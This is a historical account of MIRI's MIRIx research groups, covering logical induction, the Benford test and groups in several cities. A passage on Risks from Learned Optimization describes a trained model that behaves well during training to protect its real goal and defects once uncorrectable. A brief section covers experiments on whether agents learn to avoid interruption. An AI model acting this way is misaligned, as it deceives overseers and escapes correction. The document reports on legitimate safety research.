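# MIRI's Alignment Research Field Guide and the MIRIx Research Groups

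## Why MIRI paid for outside research groups in 2014

The MIRIx groups were small groups that met to work on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, paid their basic expenses from 2014 until it discontinued the programme in 2024. Each group chose its own members and questions, and worked without supervision. In March 2019 MIRI's research team published the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which advises such groups on choosing questions, holding research conversations and keeping a group going.

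MIRI set up the programme because it started 2014 with several open questions and, according to its *2014 review* (2015), "very few people available to do the work". Most of its effort on the research programme that year went into attracting new researchers and making the material easier to learn.

### Alignment theory in 2013

According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the organisation at first consisted for several years of one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky, working on early ideas about safe AI. From 2006 until early 2013 it mainly did outreach, which included a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and a long series of Yudkowsky's essays known as the Sequences. In early 2013, after passing the conference and its rationality courses to other organisations, it dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and turned to mathematics.

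The usual name for the subject at the time was "Friendly AI", which MIRI (2013) defined as a stably self-improving AI with humane values. "Alignment" was only starting to replace it. MIRI already used the word "aligned" in the introduction to its first technical agenda, reproduced in part in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, where a commenter welcomed the change, having found "friendly" and "unfriendly" silly and anthropomorphic. In the same introduction, MIRI stated the premise of what people now call alignment theory, which is that theoretical research done today will make it easier to design aligned smarter-than-human systems later. Alignment theory approaches the problem through argument, definition and proof instead of experiments on existing models.

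MIRI sorted the open questions in this research into "philosophy problems", such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could yet state precisely, and "math problems", which could be stated precisely. Its standard example of a math problem was the Löbian obstacle. Roughly, suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of arithmetic, that the action is safe. It can now build a successor that follows the same rule with the same formal system. To approve the successor without checking every one of its future actions, the first AI needs the general principle that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out, because such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The first AI can therefore approve only successors that reason in a weaker system,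 and those successors can approve only weaker ones still.

MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would in time become maths problems, as earlier questions about probability, information and computation had. It chose to start with the maths partly because a mathematician with the right background can pick up a clearly stated problem quickly, and can enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's views about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its blog, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours. In principle, a few friends in another city could also pick up a problem like that from a blog post.

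In practice a newcomer had little to study. MIRI credited Yudkowsky alone with far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than the whole organisation and its workshops made in 2013, but much of that work had not reached the public. Yudkowsky had a new decision theory by about 2005 but wrote it up in detail only in 2009 and 2010. Many of the problems that MIRI described in 2013 had early versions in work from 2003 to 2009, and some were still waiting to be written up at the end of 2013. Writing them up was slow. The paper on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of a researcher's time. MIRI then tried a quicker method, in which Yudkowsky explained a problem informally in a Facebook group, and the writer Rob Bensinger and others turned the result into readable posts. The first post appeared in December 2013.

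The nearest thing to a syllabus was a web page of recommended courses, which listed textbooks for people who wanted to do mathematics at MIRI. It helped at least one person, Nate Soares, who worked through several of the books, attended a workshop in 2013 and joined MIRI's staff the following April. But the textbooks taught background mathematics, and newcomers could learn about the research problems themselves only from a few papers, some blog posts and the people who had written them.

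There was also no agreed way of doing the work. MIRI considered it an open question how to produce this research efficiently, and planned to test small workshops with different structures and participants before hiring anyone. Sympathetic outsiders had trouble seeing what the plan was. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records an October 2013 meeting at which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told MIRI's leaders, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why." According to MIRI, the main complaint from the top researchers it hoped to collaborate with was that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend.

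### Workshops by invitation

People mainly entered the field through MIRI workshops. These were modeled on a week-long workshop in November 2012, where four researchers looked for a way around a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had shown that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own notion of truth, but the four found that a language can come close if it assigns probabilities to its own sentences. MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, each with 8 to 13 participants. The first lasted three weeks and the others one week, and all opened with a day or two of tutorials.

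Thirty-five researchers took part in MIRI's workshops in 2013, and another seven people visited for a first day. From June to the end of the year, MIRI received 227 serious applications. By its own count, it had judged 60 of the applicants promising, 23 of whom attended a workshop that year, and it still had 47 applications to process. That leaves 37 promising applicants who had not yet attended and about 120 whom MIRI had considered but not judged promising. The workshops exposed many people to the problems but led to less independent work than MIRI had hoped.

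One reason, according to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), was that people who had not followed the research for a long time found it hard to contribute at a workshop. They needed better tutorials and more time with the problems first. MIRI therefore reserved its research workshops mostly or solely for "veterans". It held only one research workshop in 2014, in May, and MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists nine participants, all veterans of earlier workshops.

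That was sensible if the aim was to produce proofs in a week in Berkeley, but it made it harder to take part at a time when more people wanted to. MIRI could not easily compensate by teaching. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. It hired Soares and Benja Fallenstein in April 2014, which brought the number of researchers to three. The plan included taking a series of tutorials to many cities, but in July MIRI was still developing and testing them. It was also still writing the overview of its agenda, which newcomers would need to learn what the problems were.

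### What MIRIx offered

On 29 May 2014, less than three weeks after the veterans' workshop ended, MIRI announced that it wanted to fund Friendly AI workshops organised by other people. The offer was open to mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers anywhere in the world. Organisers applied through a form and ran the event, and MIRI reimbursed their expenses. In a later notice, MIRI called these "basic expenses". Organisers could choose the format. A workshop could be some friends reading MIRI papers together, discussing them, eating snacks, writing on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or it could be several days of research with a specific approach to one problem. In the announcement, MIRI did not ask for a paper or report afterwards.

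Besides money, MIRI sometimes sent a research fellow to a group's first meeting to give tutorials and answer questions, or had one do so over Skype. It had only three researchers on staff, so it probably couldn't promise this to every group. According to its programme page, organisers would also get tips on how to run the workshop. This was about all the guidance available in 2014, since the *Field Guide* came out nearly five years later.

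A week-long workshop in Berkeley was too short for people new to the problems. Outside groups gave them more time, since a group that met every month could go over the same paper until its members understood it. An unproductive meeting also took no working time from experienced researchers. Dinner for a few friends cost a small fraction of the roughly $5,000 that MIRI had budgeted for each of its own small workshops in 2013.

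### Research and recruitment

MIRI gave three reasons for paying outside research groups: to get more people to encounter and think about AI safety problems, to find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and to find researchers to hire. Only the first concerns the groups' own research, and in giving it MIRI did not mention what the groups might find.

MIRI's other documents from that summer point the same way, more openly. The June plan lists MIRIx under "Recruiting" and says that most of the activities under that heading would also help to build a field, but that MIRI would put recruiting first where the two conflicted sharply. A fundraising page from July says that MIRI was growing the programme "largely to grow the pool of people we can plausibly hire" over the next couple of years (MIRI, 2014). MIRI reasoned that Friendly AI research is best done as a full-time career with few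 distractions, and that it was the only place offering such jobs. Anyone who believes both things will not expect much of the research to come from people with day jobs, however keen, but will want to know who those people are.

By MIRI's own standard, if one member of a group went on to a research post, the group was worth many times what MIRI spent on its dinners, even if it proved nothing and broke up after six months. A group that read papers for five years without sending anyone on to such a post had met only the first and vaguest of MIRI's aims.

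MIRI had some hopes for the research itself. It had learned in 2013 that a broad community could do much of the work, because many of the problems looked like ordinary open questions in logic, computer science, economics or philosophy. But it had also learned that the people who contributed most were those who thought about the problems with Friendly AI in mind. Somebody writing only for a mathematics journal could work on a closely related subject and produce nothing useful. People who spent a Saturday reading MIRI's papers were at least likely to have Friendly AI in mind.

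MIRI had also just seen such people at work, because the first group was older than the programme. On 20 April 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant invited readers of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of alignment took place, to a one-day workshop in Los Angeles the following Saturday. Garrabrant explained in *Southern California FAI Workshop* (2014) that the organisers came from the local LessWrong meetup. They modelled the day on MIRI's workshops, which some of them had attended, but had no other affiliation with MIRI. Garrabrant wrote that participants did not need experience in AI but probably needed some in mathematics, and that it would help to have looked at one or two of five linked papers. MIRI paid for the food. Nine people came, and *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop* reports that they kept to the subject for about seven hours and then had dinner.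 The event MIRI described in its announcement a month later looks very similar, including the papers and the dinner.

Garrabrant was also the sort of person the workshops missed. According to his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, at this point he had never contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, though he had been working for months on one of its central problems. The other founder, Abram Demski, had attended the July 2013 workshop.

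The organisers of what became MIRIx first called their event a "Mini-MIRI Workshop". Under the announcement, a reader named Alex Mennen suggested dropping MIRI's name, since MIRI was not running the event, and Garrabrant changed the title accordingly. Years later, when a reader of the *Field Guide* asked what a MIRIx chapter was, one of the founders gave a fuller account. This founder, who refers to "Scott Garrabrant, me, and a few others", is almost certainly Demski, the only co-founder Garrabrant names. In this account, MIRI itself contacted the organisers because the title implied that MIRI was running the events, and it proposed "MIRIx" instead. The model was TEDx, the local events that volunteers plan under a free licence from the TED conferences. Both accounts can be true, since Mennen may have objected in public and MIRI in private.

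The name MIRIx suited the arrangement, in which MIRI lent its label and paid the expenses while others organised the groups. In July 2014, within about two months of the launch, MIRI counted eight groups that it supported around the world. It called them "discussion/research groups", a term that covered both friends reading papers together and teams attempting new proofs.

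## The Los Angeles group and logical induction, 2014 to 2016

The Los Angeles group attempted new proofs from the start. It wanted to know how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In September 2016, less than two and a half years after the group first met, MIRI published an answer called logical induction, whose main idea came from one of the group's founders. The group's work is the best documented of any MIRIx group's, largely because Scott Garrabrant later wrote a month-by-month account of it.

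### Two proposals for one problem

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical fact that the axioms already settle but nobody has worked out. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain it with the example of a computer whose program you know but whose output you can't predict. You might not know the input, because it depended on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you might know that the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have done the calculation. The second case is logical uncertainty, because you could eventually find the answer by thinking, whereas you couldn't work out how the coin landed that way.

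Standard probability theory deals only with the coin. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, 1+1=2 implies every true mathematical statement, so someone who obeyed the rule would have to be as sure of every true statement about the digits of π as of 1+1=2. They would have to know all of mathematics already. No person or AI system does, and MIRI wanted a theory of how a reasoner should think about computations it lacks the resources to run.

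Garrabrant had been working on this since 2013. The proposal then was to start with some probabilities, find a set of sentences whose probabilities should add up to one but don't, adjust them to bring the sum closer to one, and repeat. Garrabrant conjectured that the process would converge but had no proof. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant described the idea in December 2013 to Abram Demski, then just "a smart person at my local Less Wrong meet up". Demski had published a proposal for the same problem in 2012, and thought Garrabrant's was either wrong or equivalent to it. Garrabrant later agreed, and considered the meeting very lucky because Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem.

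The two began trying to prove the conjecture together. The subject also came up at the ordinary meetups. In *Meetup : West LA Meetup-indexical and logical uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2014) announced a discussion of it for 29 January in a wine bar. One participant recalled in the comments on *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop* that the group divided its time at the first workshop in April equally between Demski's proposal, repairing inconsistent probabilities, and ways around Löb's theorem. The hosts then talked about repairing inconsistent probabilities for another seven hours.

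Garrabrant had new results to present at the next meeting, on 14 June. The notice, *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting*, also asked for some mathematics. It ruled out discussing how to make an approximate version of such a reasoner fast enough for real-world use, because Garrabrant wanted to follow MIRI's guidelines on avoiding research that might increase the danger from AI.

At some point the founders gave up on the proposal because, according to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, learning "A implies B" could drastically lower the probability of B. That is clearly wrong, since "A implies B" only rules out cases where A is true and B is false. Removing those cases can raise the probability of B or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it.

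### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to talk about logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Paul Christiano. They presented the proposal, though they had already abandoned it. The conversation then turned to a simpler case, in which a reasoner should give probability 1/10 to some very late digit of π being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant suggested the Benford test to the Los Angeles group as a new project.

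The name comes from Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1, 18% with 2 and 5% with 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law. A number starts with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm lies between 0 and log₁₀(2), which is about 0.301. For the powers of 3, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of them fall in that range.

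In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) apply this to a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first number is 27, and the second is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s in it. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit, though that digit is fixed and not random. Someone who has to answer quickly and knows no shortcut can do no better than to give a probability of 0.301 that it is a 1.

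An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities for "the first digit of the nth number is a 1" approach log₁₀(2) as n grows, while its running time stays within a fixed limit for each n. The test uses a whole sequence of statements because a single one would be too easy. Garrabrant explains, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), that a machine that searches through all possible proofs will eventually give the right answer, 1 or 0, to any statement that has a proof or disproof. The questions therefore have to get harder as the machine gets more time, or they won't test how it guesses.

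A program could also pass the test by having 0.301 written into it. The group wanted an algorithm that would find the right number itself, both for this sequence and for any other that looks like a series of tosses of a biased coin. To define "looks like", Garrabrant and colleagues consider short, fast programs that pick out some of the statements in the sequence, such as every third one. The sequence is an "irreducible pattern" with probability p if, for any such program, the share of true statements among the first m it picks stays close to p. The permitted gap is proportional to the length of the program and to √(log log m)/√m. The second factor is about how far the share of heads in m real coin tosses strays from its expected value. An algorithm passes the generalized test if its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern. The group assumed that the Benford sequence is an irreducible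 pattern, which nobody has proved.

This was a small stand-in for the question of how to reason well about unproved mathematics. People had suggested many properties that such reasoning should have, but nobody knew what would count as a solution. In the Benford case, nearly everyone can agree on the answer before seeing a theory. To find that answer unaided, an algorithm has to work out which earlier statements resemble the current one, how often those were true, and whether any quick rule would do better. A mathematician does the same things when guessing whether a conjecture is true.

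The group worked on the test for about six months and, in Garrabrant's words, "repeatedly" failed. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) later described one failed attempt, which used randomly chosen programs and was inspired by Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours short programs. Garrabrant thought the attempt worth writing up only because its failure was surprising.

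### From the first algorithm to a market

In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, and called it "really hacky and ugly". To assign a probability to a statement, it tests possible probabilities against classes of statements that include that one, each picked out by a short program. A probability does well if, for every such class, there is a simple class where about that fraction of the already checked statements belonging to both are true. For a Benford statement, the class of all statements of that form meets this condition for 0.301, because about the same fraction of statements is true in every part of it that a fast program can pick out. No other number does as well in the long run. The algorithm has to run pairs of short programs on one earlier statement after another, so it was never going to be practical.

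Writing this up was going to be a chore, so Garrabrant asked MIRI for a summer job to do it and became a contractor instead. The paper came out that autumn with six authors: Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar, Demski, Joanna Garrabrant, George Koleszarik and Evan Lloyd. Four listed a Los Angeles university as an affiliation. A version with a seventh author, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, appeared at a conference on artificial general intelligence in July 2016.

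While working on the paper, Garrabrant noticed that the algorithm's probabilities might never settle on a number for statements that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The probabilities in Demski's older method do settle, and the final ones are "coherent": every provable statement gets 1, every disprovable one gets 0, and the probability of any statement A equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". But the method reaches coherence only after infinite time, and it can make poor guesses before then. The Benford paper ends with the question of whether one machine could both make good guesses in finite time and settle on coherent probabilities. This was now Garrabrant's goal, partly because he hoped that a method that did both would have to be less ad hoc.

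Most of the following year went into bringing the two properties closer together. At MIRI's first summer fellows program, in July 2015, Garrabrant defined an intermediate goal, which *Inductive Coherence* (2016) sets out in full. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a method that is coherent only in the limit could give each output a probability of 100% until it had run the program. Because exactly one output can be right, an inductively coherent method must give the three outputs probabilities that add up to nearly 1 for the nth input when n is large, even if it has no time to run the program on that input. A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method can do this.

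In November 2015 Garrabrant found a much cleaner algorithm for the Benford test. It used "sleeping experts", a set of hypotheses that each give probabilities on some days and not on others. Garrabrant joined MIRI's staff full-time in December, and in January found a way to pass a stronger form of the test, using a lemma that a colleague, Jessica Taylor, had proved for another purpose.

In February 2016, Garrabrant had the decisive idea while walking to work. If probabilities are treated as prices at which anyone can bet, one kind of gambler can make unlimited money when the prices fail the Benford test, and another kind can when they are incoherent in the limit. So it might be enough to require prices that no gambler with finite starting wealth can exploit in this way. Taylor pointed out that they could use gamblers whose bets change continuously with the prices, and by the end of the day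 the two had shown that such a market exists, passes the Benford test and is coherent in the limit. The next six months went mainly into tidying up the theory. For much of that time, MIRI's researchers weren't sure they wanted to publish it.

### The logical induction criterion

Informally, a reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no bettor can win an unlimited amount by betting against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount and thinking for a reasonable time each day.

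Logical induction uses a weaker form of an old argument. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by pointing out that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows just one theorem that the customer doesn't can guarantee a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit how much computing the bookmaker can do.

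More exactly, the definition has these parts:

- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%.
- A *deductive process* is a growing list of proved statements, finite on any given day.
- A *trader* decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. An efficient trader needs an amount of time for day n that is at most polynomial in n.
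- To value a trader's cash and shares on day n, take every way of calling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. Each gives one possible value. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of all such values, over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

A market satisfies the criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues then call it a logical inductor.

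If a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. Until the proof arrives, the trader's possible loss grows by 50 cents a day. After that, every share is worth a dollar, so the possible loss stops growing and the trader gains another 50 cents each day.

The criterion covers the Benford test in much the same way. If the price of "the first digit is a 1" stayed near 40 cents, a trader could sell shares at 40 cents and pay out about 30 cents on average, as long as it didn't have too many bets open while it waited for slow proofs. Incoherent prices are even easier to exploit. If a statement ended up at 40 cents and its negation at 50, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and be sure of a dollar, without knowing what the statement was about.

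The continuity condition is needed because some statements are about the market itself. An example is "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". The statement is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. If traders switch abruptly from buying to selling, they keep trading at every price. But if a trader's orders change continuously with the price, then somewhere between the prices at which it buys and those at which it sells, it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor by combining more and more traders into one large trader as the days go by, and setting each day's prices so that this trader has almost nothing to gain.

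They prove that this works for any deductive process. Many other properties follow from the same criterion. For example, a logical inductor learns to give high probabilities to theorems of a recognisable kind long before the deductive process proves them. The algorithm isn't a usable tool, however, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, it can't choose which questions to work on, and nobody can compute in advance how long it will take to become accurate. Even so, in the slides for a talk on *Logical Induction*, the co-author Andrew Critch wrote that he hadn't expected anyone to solve the problem in this way for at least a decade.

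### How much of this the group did

The group had mostly finished its part by March 2015. Its members had met in their free time and come away with a well-chosen problem and an inelegant solution. Garrabrant reports proposing the problem and finding the algorithm, but says little else about who did what. The other authors contributed enough to be named on the paper.

MIRI was paying Garrabrant during the later steps, many of which took place at MIRI events or in its office. *Logical Induction* lists five authors, all affiliated with MIRI, and only Garrabrant was also an author of the first version of the Benford paper. *Logical Induction* thanks Demski for comments and discussions. It also acknowledges contributions from the Los Angeles group, two other MIRIx groups and the summer fellows, but does not describe those contributions. Critch's slides credit Garrabrant with "the core idea". Garrabrant,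 a founder of the Los Angeles group, began the work there and did much of it, but it would be wrong to say that a MIRIx group solved logical induction.

How much the founders needed the group is also unclear. They had been working together for about four months before the first workshop, and each had arrived with a proposal. Demski's was already well known among the few people interested in it. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, it was the best proposal so far, and the participants were looking for a way to improve on it. The group may have mattered most because it brought Garrabrant into contact with MIRI, where the August conversation about digits of π seems to have led to the Benford test. But Demski had already been to a MIRI workshop and could have introduced him without the group.

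The group was older than both MIRI's programme and its guide, so neither brought it together. The case also stands out only because it went well. One of the group's founders wrote the leading proposal in its field, so it would be a mistake to judge what an average MIRIx group could do from this one.

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* recommends starting with one or two partners before inviting more people, and working on your own questions instead of the field's. Garrabrant and Demski did both. But Demski posted the guide in 2019, and it describes its recommended procedure as resembling "how much of the progress at MIRI happens". Some of the advice may well come from what happened in Los Angeles. If so, the case isn't independent evidence that the advice works.

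The group's later work would be a better test of the arrangement itself, because by November 2017 MIRI listed both founders as its own researchers. Alex Mennen, the reader who had objected to the title "Mini-MIRI Workshop" in 2014, became the group's contact at some point and was still on MIRI's final list of groups when the programme closed. Mennen also took part in a July 2018 workshop for research interns as one of the participants from MIRI, so the group may have continued to help MIRI find people. It seems to have left no public record of its later meetings. They may have been useful to those who came, but no result comparable to the Benford paper is known from them.

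## Groups in other cities before the guide, 2014 to early 2019

Groups in other cities left much less evidence. For most of them, the main source is a list of 15 groups and their contacts, which MIRI kept on its programme page after closing the programme in 2024. The list has no dates or results, and it omits at least one group, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, that was certainly active in 2015. It includes groups in Oxford, Canberra, Prague, Tel Aviv, Kagoshima in Japan, and Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. For four of these seven, the list entry is the only known evidence.

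### Tel Aviv and Waterloo

The Tel Aviv group held a workshop on 18 July 2014, seven weeks after MIRI announced the programme. The workshop's notice, *MIRIx Tel-Aviv*, gave the subject as how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, for use in updateless decision theory. Like the Los Angeles group, the Tel Aviv group was connected to a local LessWrong meetup, which according to *LessWrong Israel* has met regularly since about 2013.

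That theory tells an agent to choose the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. To find it, the agent must work out what would follow from each possible output of its own program. These are mathematical questions, which led the Tel Aviv group to logical uncertainty, the problem Garrabrant and Demski were working on.

The next related event on record is an August 2015 talk by Vladimir Slepnev, announced in *Logical Counterfactuals, Tel Aviv*. Slepnev was a visitor who had attended a MIRI workshop in 2013. Logical counterfactuals are statements about what would be true if some mathematical fact were different, and an updateless agent needs them too. The notice doesn't mention MIRIx, so this may have been an ordinary meetup. The group seems to have published nothing under its own name.

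The fullest account of an ordinary meeting is *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015), from Waterloo. Four people met on 7 February 2015 to discuss three papers on logical uncertainty, by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski. They spent most of their time on Christiano's and worked out why its rule for updating probabilities relies on a particular measure of distance. One of them also noticed a connection with quantum logic. Sam Eisenstat, the organiser, explained a property of some methods closely related to Fallenstein's and conjectured that Fallenstein's method had it too.

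They also found out how much they would have to learn. Eisenstat counted five fields that the papers drew on, from computability theory to semidefinite programming. Eisenstat thought first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, was the most important and offered to lecture on it. A week later, *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* set out a plan to continue with the same three papers. Beginners could read four chapters of a logic textbook, or an easier book if they needed one, and bring anything they were stuck on to the start of the next workshop.

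Three months after the first of these meetings, Eisenstat attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory, and by November 2017 MIRI listed Eisenstat as one of its researchers. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) credits Eisenstat with the "untrollable prior", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that nobody can push them up and down forever by choosing which proofs to reveal. The result concerns the problem that the four people in Waterloo had been reading about. Garrabrant, who led that part of MIRI's research, rated it as weak-to-modest progress.

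### Oxford and *Risks from Learned Optimization*

The earliest known MIRIx event in Oxford was a workshop to develop the technical agenda for AI safety, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the university, hosted with MIRI. FHI names eight participants, including Paul Christiano, Katja Grace of MIRI, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Most of them already worked on such questions professionally, so the workshop can't have introduced many new people to the field. FHI gave no date for the workshop, and it has no known connection to the later Oxford group, whose contact was Vladimir Mikulik.

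*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced some of the basic vocabulary of the field. Mikulik, from that group, co-wrote it with Garrabrant and three others.

Developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure. Evan Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens if the trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans for the one that best serves some goal. That goal may differ from the developers' measure. Hubinger gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose a developer trains a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, and rewards it for reaching the end. The model might learn to look for the end or to look for the arrow, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour in these mazes. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle,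 a model that learned to look for the arrow will navigate well but go to the wrong place. "Inner alignment" is the problem of making the model's goal match the measure, while "outer alignment" is the problem of choosing a measure that matches what people want.

Hubinger worried most about a model that understands it is in training. It might go to the end of the maze for now, so that training doesn't change its real goal, and go for the arrows once nobody can correct it. Hubinger guessed that most of the existential risk from AI came from failures of inner alignment, and mainly from this kind. He described the paper as "our best guess currently" and was more confident in some of its arguments than in others. The paper has very few proofs and no experiments, so people who were good at this sort of work could do it in someone's living room.

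All the records of the paper's origin, however, suggest that it began in Berkeley in the summer of 2018. MIRI ran a ten-week research internship that summer, and its interns also attended the AI Summer Fellows Program, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. According to MIRI (2018), the interns' work included writing up early research on "subsystem alignment", the heading under which MIRI later reported the paper. Hubinger was one of the interns and, by his own account, worked on the paper with Mikulik and others at the fellows program. A third author, Joar Skalse, also attended the program and wrote one of the fellows' posts from 10 July 2018 that Pace (2019) collects in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*.

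Nobody involved seems to have credited the Oxford group. In its review of 2018, MIRI calls Mikulik, Skalse and Chris van Merwijk "external collaborators" and does not mention Oxford. Hubinger and colleagues give special thanks to 14 people by name but to no MIRIx group, whereas *Logical Induction* thanked three such groups. Mikulik may well have discussed the paper with the group, but he may also have become its contact only after that summer, in which case the programme could have led to the group rather than the reverse.

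This matters for judging the groups because the fellows programme gave newcomers something the groups did not, two and a half weeks of working alongside MIRI's own researchers. MIRI thought the 2018 programme was better than earlier ones at starting collaborations between newcomers and its researchers. It was also hard to get into, with over 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 the year before.

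### Richard Möhn in Kagoshima

Richard Möhn, the contact for the Kagoshima group, was one of the people who did not get in. In 2016 he explained his situation on LessWrong and asked for advice. He had finished studying computer science the year before and was a research student at Kagoshima University. In Japan, a research student studies or does research without working towards a degree. He had chosen AI safety because he thought it was important and few people worked on it. He was living on his savings, which would run out some time after his position ended in March 2017, and he had strong personal reasons for staying in Kagoshima.

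He had read all the papers in MIRI's agenda. MIRI's summer fellows programme had narrowly rejected him, and CFAR had turned him down for a workshop on AI safety strategy but said it might put him in the next one. One reader took his unwillingness to leave Kagoshima as a sign that he was less committed than he claimed.

Möhn was more comfortable with MIRI's kind of mathematics than with the mathematics of machine learning, but his research group did machine learning. He expected that if he recommended provability logic to them, they would "get big eyes and say Whoa!, but no more". He didn't know enough Japanese, and the students didn't know enough English, to talk about AI safety over lunch. Most of the literature was in English. Elsewhere in Japan, he knew of only a philosopher in Nagano who had taught a course on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a centre in Kyoto with some interest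 in the effects of AI.

Möhn's supervisor was gradually becoming interested in AI safety, partly through Möhn and partly through Japanese websites, and let him give presentations on it to other students. Möhn also ran experiments on interruptibility, the question of whether an AI system will learn to behave differently because people sometimes stop it. In one, a program learned to control a cart, and Möhn interrupted it whenever the cart crossed a certain line. He compared where the cart spent its time with and without interruptions, to see whether they taught the program to keep to the left, away from the line.

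Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a flaw in the comparison. An uninterrupted cart can cross the line and come back, and Möhn was counting the time after its return. The interrupted cart never gets that extra time, so it could appear biased to the left even if the program had learned the same behaviour. When Möhn changed the method to stop counting at the first crossing, it was no longer obvious that interruptions had any such effect. This kind of mistake is easy to make and hard to notice alone, and Möhn learned of it from someone online, not from a colleague or, as far as anyone can tell, from his group.

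He doesn't mention MIRIx in these comments, so it is unclear when the Kagoshima group met or whether anyone else came. The programme could probably have done little for him, because he needed a salary and people nearby to talk to, whereas MIRI was offering to pay for snacks and dinners. He later worked as a software developer.

### Canberra, Prague and the two Cambridges

There seems to be no public account of any meeting in Canberra, Prague or either Cambridge. It isn't clear that all four groups existed before 2019.

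The contacts for two of these cities did serious work in AI safety. Tom Everitt, the contact for Canberra, was at the Australian National University and co-wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which surveys the known safety problems of artificial general intelligence and the research on solving them. Nothing connects the review to a MIRIx group, though it would have suited one as a reading list. Tomáš Gavenčiak, the contact for Prague, was still publishing on AI safety in 2026 and posted a call for applications to that year's Human-Aligned AI Summer School. MIRI had spoken at a school of the same name in Prague in 2018, so there was alignment activity in the city, though the MIRIx group's part in it is unclear.

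The only detail available about the groups in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, is one name for each, John Aspden for the first and James Babcock for the second. Two people from MIRI ran an AI safety retreat in 2018 for students and alumni of MIT, which is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but MIRI doesn't mention the group there in connection with the retreat.

The four groups may have done more than the public record shows, since MIRI had not asked for reports and informal reading groups rarely publish minutes. The Waterloo meeting is on record only because Eisenstat wrote to a mailing list with a public archive, where the report has had ten views. No one seems to have announced the end of any of the seven groups. All of them were still on MIRI's list in 2024, but some may have stopped meeting years earlier.

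### How many organisers reached MIRI

MIRI had hoped to find workshop participants and future staff through the groups. The seven groups had eight contacts, since Tel Aviv had two, Joshua Fox and Vanessa Kosoy. MIRI has published the names of participants for 15 workshops held between May 2015 and July 2018, and Kosoy is the only one of the eight contacts among them. Kosoy attended an introductory workshop on logical uncertainty in May 2015, later became a MIRI research associate, and in 2018 won first prize in a round of the AI Alignment Prize. None of the eight is among the four researchers MIRI named as new hires in its updates on 2018.

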